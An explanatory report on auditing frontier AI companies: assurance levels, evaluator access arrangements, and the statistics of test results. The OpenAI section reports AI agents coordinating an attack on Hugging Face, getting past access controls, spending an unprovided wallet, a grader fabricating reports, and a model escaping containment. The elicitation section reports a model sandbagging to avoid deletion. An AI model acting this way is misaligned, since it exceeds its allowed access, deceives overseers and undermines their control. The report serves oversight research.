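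### Four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks an auditor should consider into four categories and compare these categories with existing rules. The American rules they use are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both apply to frontier developers.

| Risk | Example | Do the California and New York laws cover it? | Does the EU Code of Practice cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
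| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | A model permanently deletes a user's critical files | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | A thief copies a model's weights | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | No | Partly |

Illinois has a similar gap. Its Act covers only single catastrophic incidents, so an auditor there has no duty to check whether a chatbot encourages lonely users to harm themselves.

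For each category, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices. If a company claims that only 50 employees can access a model's weights, the auditor would count them and assess whether 50 is too many.

Brundage and colleagues tested their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI. The four categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve a frontier model, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm, such as invented citations in a book about machine learning. This is some evidence that the list is complete, but the database can only include incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it might miss a successful theft of a model's weights.

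Brundage and colleagues limit audits to harms that an auditor can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. They deliberately leave slow changes to society off the list, such as economic upheaval or people losing skills because they rely on AI.

### Models, hardware and governance

An auditor who wants to understand these risks has to examine three parts of a company.

*Models and systems* include every model the company has, along with the filters, instructions and login checks around each one. A frontier developer has many models at once, which may include a large one, a cheaper and faster one, a version with different safeguards for a government customer, and several still in training.

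*Computing hardware* matters partly because a thief could get in through it, and partly because its use shows what the company is doing. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips, but its records account for the use of only 80,000 last month. The developer may have trained a model without telling the auditor, or it may keep poor records, and the auditor would want to know about either.

*Governance* covers who decides on a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel free to object. Examining it also helps an auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents. A risk assessment deserves more suspicion, for example, if its writers would have lost a bonus by delaying the release.

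Few people can judge all of this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team because it cannot audit a role it lacks. Krywko also reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for rigorous audits. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors for specialities such as security and biology, which makes a company-wide audit slower to organise and more expensive than a test of one model.

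### Right about the product, wrong about the company

The argument for paying more for a wider audit is that an auditor can describe a product correctly and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which means judging the whole from only a part or a simplified version of it.

An auditor may examine only a developer's flagship chatbot, which is easy to find and which the developer has good reason to make safe. The same developer may also have research models, previews for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the chatbot. A favourable report on the chatbot would be accurate, but the main danger could be in one of these other systems.

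A pilot in August 2026 shows that testing one model can fall far short of assessing the whole company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that Google could not see. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that Google introduced this model as the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family. The partners wanted to prove that the method worked, and they published no safety score. A perfect score would still have given the public almost no information about Google's most capable models.

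Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. A chatbot might refuse to plan a burglary but answer a question about a lock in one conversation and another about an alarm in the next. A model that is harmless in conversation may also become dangerous once a developer connects it to a web browser and a payment system and lets it work alone for hours. Conversely, an auditor who tests a model alone may overestimate its risk, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

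A security audit that covers only a company's public interface can miss poor protection of the servers that store the model's weights. The interface might have passwords, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, but an intruder who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and suspect many other thefts that the public doesn't know about.

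An audit that avoids all three mistakes could still be out of date soon afterwards, because a developer can loosen a filter or give a model a new tool.

Narrow audits are still useful. A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot needs to know how it handles medical questions, and a company-wide audit may not go into that much detail. Brundage and colleagues accept audits of a single system, as long as the auditor explains how the findings relate to the rest of the company. But a developer misuses such an audit when it advertises the result as proof that the company is safe.

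### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
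|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Evidence | API access to several versions of a system, some with safeguards off; selected documents; the company's written statements; a few interviews | Grey-box access to key systems; safety cases; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; any record, process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring of models and computing | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams |
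| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; staff ignoring policy in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or the chip supply | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
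| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Ready when? (forecast of January 2026) | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The *safety cases* in the table are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors may find errors and negligence, but they are unlikely to detect deliberate deception by the company. AAL-1 auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. AAL-2 auditors check much more for themselves, but they still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is hiding anything. A dishonest company could, for example, leave a model off the list from which they choose samples.

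METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits, shows this reliance on trust. The reviewers saw unredacted internal material, but they also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming assumptions their assessment depended on. This was a sensible way to save time, but a false answer could have undermined the conclusion without METR knowing.

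An auditor can still expose a weak argument by reading carefully, without suspecting anyone of lying. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey on how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of problems with its sample size and with the detail and framing of its questions.

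Brundage and colleagues give their cost figures "with very high uncertainty". Their single estimate for AAL-3 and AAL-4 together looks low for AAL-4, which adds surprise inspections, extra audit teams and tests that destroy samples of the hardware.

Even so, a large developer should be able to afford AAL-2. A $1 million audit would cost no more than the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation, and that amount is small even for the smallest company under the audit rule. But Illinois doesn't require any particular level of assurance, so its fines give a developer little reason to buy more than the cheapest audit that complies.

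Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These could, for example, be defined as companies that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best. They concede that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. They intend AAL-4 for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

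### Has any audit reached AAL-2?

As of early December 2026, no completed audit appears to carry the label AAL-2. METR has come closest, with one broad assessment and one deep one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies rather than particular models, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for new releases. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment was therefore not limited to models already on sale. But METR relied partly on the companies' own accounts, while an AAL-2 auditor should rely mainly on direct evidence gathered over months.

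The deep assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low, and also thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

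METR had less to work with in other reviews. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 using API access and some information from Anthropic, and it refers readers to the October assessment for a fuller picture (METR, 2026). For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the August report. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company removed nothing.

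The October assessment may have come close to AAL-2 in depth, but it covered only one subject. METR did not check how well Anthropic protects its weights or whether its chatbot harms vulnerable users. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it.

Nobody seems to have completed an AAL-2 audit, but Brundage and colleagues forecast only that such audits would be feasible by mid-2026, so they may have been right. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans pilot audits but does not intend to become the industry's auditor. Mowshowitz (2026) describes a longer engagement, now under way, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, are due to spend four months inside OpenAI, he writes. That is long enough for AAL-2,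 but Apollo, too, will examine only selected questions.

### One developer, two models

A developer might sell a well-tested chatbot while its engineers use a stronger, unreleased model to write code and run experiments on the company's servers. The developer might hire an auditor because it wants a statement to publish.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks on the chatbot. It could truthfully write:

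> We tested the chatbot for three weeks and found no sign that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. We relied on the company's description of its safeguards. We did not examine any other model.

All of this could be true even if the internal model could break into a bank. If the auditor spent the three weeks on the internal model instead, it might learn more about the company's risks but could say little about the chatbot.

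At AAL-2, the auditor has six months and asks to see both models:

> We repeated a sample of the company's tests on both models and got similar results. The chatbot we tested is the one customers use. We checked 40 approvals for staff to use the internal model, and in three cases staff had started using it before getting approval. We assume that our samples are typical and that the company told us about all its models.

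An auditor at this level can find sloppiness like the three late approvals. A buyer who saw only the chatbot's test results would not have known about them. But the auditor would probably miss a third model that the developer wanted to keep secret.

At AAL-3, the auditor has followed the company for two years and can look at anything:

> We saw every major training run and every significant use of both models. The company's computing records rule out an undisclosed training run above the agreed size. We reviewed each decision to give the internal model more access to the company's servers at the time managers made it. We assume that nobody tampered with our monitoring.

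Only at AAL-4 could the auditor drop the assumption about tampering:

> Tests of the chips and tamper-evident logs confirm that the company trained no other model above the agreed size, and that nobody ran either model without the agreed safeguards. We expect that we would have detected an attempt to deceive us.

Nobody can yet make the AAL-4 statement truthfully, because the methods do not exist. Even if they did, the auditor would be confirming particular facts about the internal model with great confidence, not certifying that the model is safe. Whether those facts establish safety depends on what tests can show.

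### OpenAI's agents and the models nobody could buy

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows why an audit of the chatbot alone would be inadequate. OpenAI was testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's investigators found that about 700 agents, or separate running copies that act on their own, took part in the attack over six days. People had previously believed that one or two were responsible. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) adds that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to work out how to beat a hacking test.

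An auditor who examined one copy of the model in an ordinary conversation would have missed this coordination. This is a real example of how auditing one part of a system can miss what the parts do together.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, which included attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the company said that all six happened during training or evaluation. By mid-October its public list had grown to 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes several of the latest:

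- An internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another AI model, which was grading the work, did not consistently mark this as a problem.
- A model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned", and made a payment with it.
- On 6 October a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

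The hospital case also shows why an auditor may need to examine the grader as well as the model. Grades given during training can teach a model which behaviour to repeat, so a grader that misses cheating may encourage more of it.

The four cases that OpenAI disclosed in the week of 16 October had all happened in June, but the company did not know about three of them until August or September. If an auditor had asked in July for a complete list of incidents, OpenAI could have answered honestly and still left those three out. A company's written statements are therefore a weak basis for an audit, even when the company is honest. An AAL-2 auditor with samples of the test logs would have had some chance of finding the cases before OpenAI did.

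On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filter on internet address look-ups and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

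A product test could not have revealed either fault, because both were in the company's infrastructure. An auditor with access to that infrastructure could have tried the filter and the switch before a model did. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. OpenAI also says it can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outsider could check this by timing it, but only if the audit covers training.

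Many audit proposals treat internal use as the main gap in coverage, and some developers have begun to address it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its safety framework, and elsewhere recommends evaluating the risks before broad internal use. Illinois will require every large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use. But OpenAI treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and many of the known incidents happened in research, before staff were using the model for ordinary work. If a developer's framework defined internal use as use by employees, an auditor could find full compliance without examining a training run.

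Even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover the model's training. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. They could explain much of what the agents did, but not why the model had become inclined to do it. MINT Research reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. OpenAI's own analysis, however, had found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and the company wrote that training had then reinforced it.

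Apollo proposes *training-run assessments* to fill this gap. Outsiders would test versions of a model saved during training, examine the training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo worries that a model could start scheming partway through training and then learn to hide it, so that tests of the finished model would find nothing.

Apollo has some evidence that behaviour changes a lot during training. It tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with its grader against its developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. The result shows that one version of a model is a poor guide to another. It does not show that bad behaviour becomes hidden before release, because testing only the later version would have caught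 the problem.

Developers already do some of this checking themselves. MINT Research notes that Anthropic screens its training tasks but has admitted that the screening did not catch every problematic task in time. Outsiders may soon see more of this work, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that evaluators working inside the company will start with models in training and internal use.

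## What auditors are allowed to see

An audit may officially cover a company's training runs even if the auditor never sees the training data or speaks to the engineers. The developer decides how much access to give unless a law gives the auditor a right to it. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, and enough of the terms are public to compare the arrangements.

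### What an auditor can learn from the model

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which lets the auditor send the system questions and see its answers, because only the system's own outputs are concrete evidence about it. Sending questions takes few resources and can be repeated thousands of times, and a tester who sees only answers poses less of a security risk. The paper goes too far in treating the answers as a guaranteed guide to how the system behaves in practice, because models now often recognise a test and may behave differently in one.

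Casper and colleagues argued the same year that auditors cannot rigorously audit a model from its answers alone. One difficulty is that an answer doesn't reveal its cause. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer may have trained the model to refuse, a separate filter may have blocked the question, or the model may lack the information. If only the filter prevents an answer, someone who steals the weights can run the model without it.

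When a model doesn't give a useful answer to a harmful request, an auditor can help determine whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the answer by asking again with the safeguards off. The developer either turns off the filters or supplies a version of the model that was not trained to refuse. If that version gives a useful answer, the public's protection depends on the safeguards, and the auditor has to test them separately.

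Such tests also carry risks. Anthropic ran some hacking evaluations without the filters and monitoring of its public models, and the models reached real systems. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company halted all its hacking evaluations the day it found transcripts suggesting possible internet access. Anthropic now plans tighter controls on test environments run by outside partners. An auditor who asks for a model without safeguards needs to run it in an environment isolated from real systems.

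Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the auditor chooses, can help show whether a model gives vague answers on a subject because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. The auditor trains a copy on, say, a few hundred questions with good answers, then asks new questions. If the answers improve far more than the examples can explain, the model probably already had the knowledge. The auditor can also use the number of examples needed to roughly estimate how much work it would take someone who stole the model to undo its safeguards. If the model still fails, the auditor has better evidence that it can't answer well, though a more skilled team might have succeeded.

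An auditor with access to the weights and the model's internal activity can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the chance of a harmful answer, and use this to find attacks that trial and error might miss. The auditor can also look for patterns of activity that accompany a behaviour such as lying, then suppress one and see whether the behaviour changes. These interpretation methods are less settled than the attack methods. A pattern that accompanies lying in the researchers' examples may be absent when the model lies in a new situation.

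### What an auditor can learn from records and staff

Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the developer had built and used the model. Training records show which behaviour earned rewards, so if a model cheats on programming tests, the auditor can look for training tasks that rewarded cheating and ask whether the developer has removed them.

Compute records show how much computing each project used. They can reveal an undeclared training run, or show whether a safety test described as extensive ran for a month or an afternoon. Incident files describe what staff noticed, when, and what they changed in response. A company may truthfully report that its monitor caught a problem, but the files might show that nobody read the alert for three weeks.

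Auditors can also use records to correct a summary. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report using non-public material and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. The mistake was small, but readers usually can't spot such errors from the summary alone. For its updated review, METR also had access to a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report.

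Interviews with employees can reveal things nobody has written down, such as a check that everyone skips before a deadline. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

Evaluators now consider this second kind of access more important than they did in 2024. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, and that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model.

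Developers have also changed what they share with auditors. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions before release since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered deception, laboratory planning and hacking. For METR's company-wide risk assessment in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their models' unedited reasoning. This was a new kind of evidence. When Casper and colleagues made their case, chatbots did not routinely write out their reasoning before answering.

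### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto a report, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

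Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a large study that METR published three weeks later. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic since 12 August, two months before the announcement. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

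The access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two versions of the company's August risk report side by side. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but readers couldn't tell from it how close to two the company's estimate was.

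METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

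Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis to check, because only METR and Anthropic have seen the data. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told reporters that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

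### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The four agreements the company announced on 16 November are narrower. In all of them, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The table adds METR's work at Anthropic for comparison.

| Evaluator | Subject | Who sets the limits | Special rules on publishing | Published by early December 2026 |
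|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The pace of AI research; Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, which grants employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can redact | A study and a review, both on 5 November |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI and Apollo agreed the scope; OpenAI approves which staff Apollo may talk to | OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable | Its terms; two reports are to follow |
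| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The agreement fixes the training run; METR sets its own priorities within it | None announced beyond the common rules | No findings yet |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI decides on requests for more access | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Its terms; a report is to follow |
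| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI and Goodfire agreed the scope | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings | No findings yet |

The most detailed public terms for auditor access are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

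The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it found that such a model routinely deceived its testers, it could tell the board committee, which gets the full report, but not the public. Many of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 involved models that nobody outside the company could use. Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

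Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo would need either the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep an accurate remark from being published if no written record supports it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

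NPR adds that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager might well stay silent under this rule. Von Arx also criticises the assessors' lack of access to Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

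METR's access is narrower at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It covers only one training run, but within that run METR can choose what to search for and which experiments to do. Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy, because its main readers are the OpenAI researchers who will use the findings to improve models. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

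Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo has the right to explain its own working conditions. Apollo has already had reason to use that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might now be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

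A delay before publication can be reasonable, because publishing a way past a safeguard before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But a delay without a deadline can have much the same effect as a veto, especially when customers are already using the model.

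### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI described a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details.

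Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

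The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The accounts are partly compatible, since an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids. But colleagues who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell what they can safely say to METR. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

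Written rules would help by specifying what staff may tell an auditor, guaranteeing that they can speak without a manager present, and protecting anyone who follows the rules. OpenAI's approved list shows who may talk, but the company can also use it to work out whom to suspect if embarrassing information leaks.

### Protecting secrets without refusing access

Developers have good reasons for some limits on access. They worry that their weights could be stolen and that rivals could learn a great deal from their training methods. Anthropic also points out that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors. These risks call for different precautions, and few justify excluding auditors altogether.

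An auditor can study the weights without being able to copy them, by working in the developer's building on the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues recommended combining technical, physical and legal safeguards of this kind. But because the developer controls the computers, it may be able to see what the auditor is testing, and the auditor has to trust that the model provided is the real one.

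Protecting trade secrets depends more on who the auditors are. A developer can screen a small team, have its members sign confidentiality agreements and give each member only the information the work requires. METR already restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. OpenAI's terms include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should make it harder for an assessor to take one company's methods to another. Even a screened team has to decide what to publish, so developers also want redactions.

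Sometimes the auditor has secrets too. A government laboratory may not want to share its questions about biological weapons, while the developer doesn't want to share its model. A *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read, could help. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted questions. Both check that the enclave will run only the program they agreed on. The enclave then releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

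OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried an enclave in a small trial with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute. The partners used a small public model and public questions in place of confidential ones, so they tested the method rather than the safety of a frontier model. An enclave also suits a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation, because an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for needs to read the transcripts themselves and follow up on anything odd.

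### When the developer refuses

Financial auditors have long had rules for clients who withhold records. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, the auditor first asks the managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, it tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails, the consequences depend on how much the gap matters:

- If the missing evidence could be important but affects only part of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, which approves the rest and identifies the exception.
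- If it could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns or issues a *disclaimer*, a statement that it cannot give an opinion.

Neither result means that the auditor found the accounts to be wrong, which would require evidence. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a developer gives an auditor access to its models but withholds its incident files. The auditor can report on the models, but must state that it has no opinion on how the company handles incidents. If the developer also withholds its internal models, an auditor of the whole company should give no overall opinion, and should not write that it "found no evidence" of danger in places it could not examine.

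Auditors can more easily show what a developer's refusal left unchecked when the audit starts from specific claims, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes. If a developer claims that its monitors cover all internal use of a model, the auditor can list the evidence needed to check that. If the developer withholds that evidence, readers can see that this claim remains unverified.

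An auditor can also judge a developer's conclusion separately from the argument for it. In its review of the February risk report, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A developer should not get credit for proving a conclusion that the auditor had to establish with other evidence.

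The agreements with Apollo and Transluce let them disclose how restrictions affected their conclusions, but readers may notice only the conclusions. A developer that withholds records from a voluntary evaluator risks little more than criticism. A listed American company has a stronger reason to show its auditor its records, because the Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept accounts on which the auditor has disclaimed an opinion.

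## What tests of a model can and cannot establish

Even an auditor that gets all the access it asks for has to interpret its test results. If a model breaks into a practice server, the auditor knows that the model can do it, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the instructions, tools and time it had. A more skilled tester might have got it to succeed.

Testers call drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*, and small choices in how they do it can change the results a lot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Users can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% for consistent accuracy at a low setting and 67.6% at its highest. A tester who used only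 the low setting would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

A model may also fail a test on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

Other abilities go unnoticed because no test for them exists yet. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because researchers had not yet built the benchmark that measures this ability.

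Successes need checking too, since models sometimes cheat. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to find cheating in its capability tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Still, an auditor can show that a model has an ability by reading the record of one success and finding no cheating, while no number of failures can show that the model lacks it.

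### What 3,000 clean trials show

Auditors also want to know how often a model does something it shouldn't. If an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all, its failure rate could still be above zero. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, provided the requests were drawn independently and at random from the kind the chatbot will receive in use.

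Let *p* be the chance that the chatbot fails on any one request. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor finds the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher failure rate the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

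With 3,000 trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, the test therefore cannot rule out a million failures a day, though the real number may be zero.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day it allows, at a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
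| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

An auditor who wants to support a claim that a model fails no more than once in ten million trials needs 30 million trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 47 million. Thirty million short questions at a cent each cost $300,000, which a large developer can afford, but the same number of long tasks at $10 each in computing would cost $300 million.

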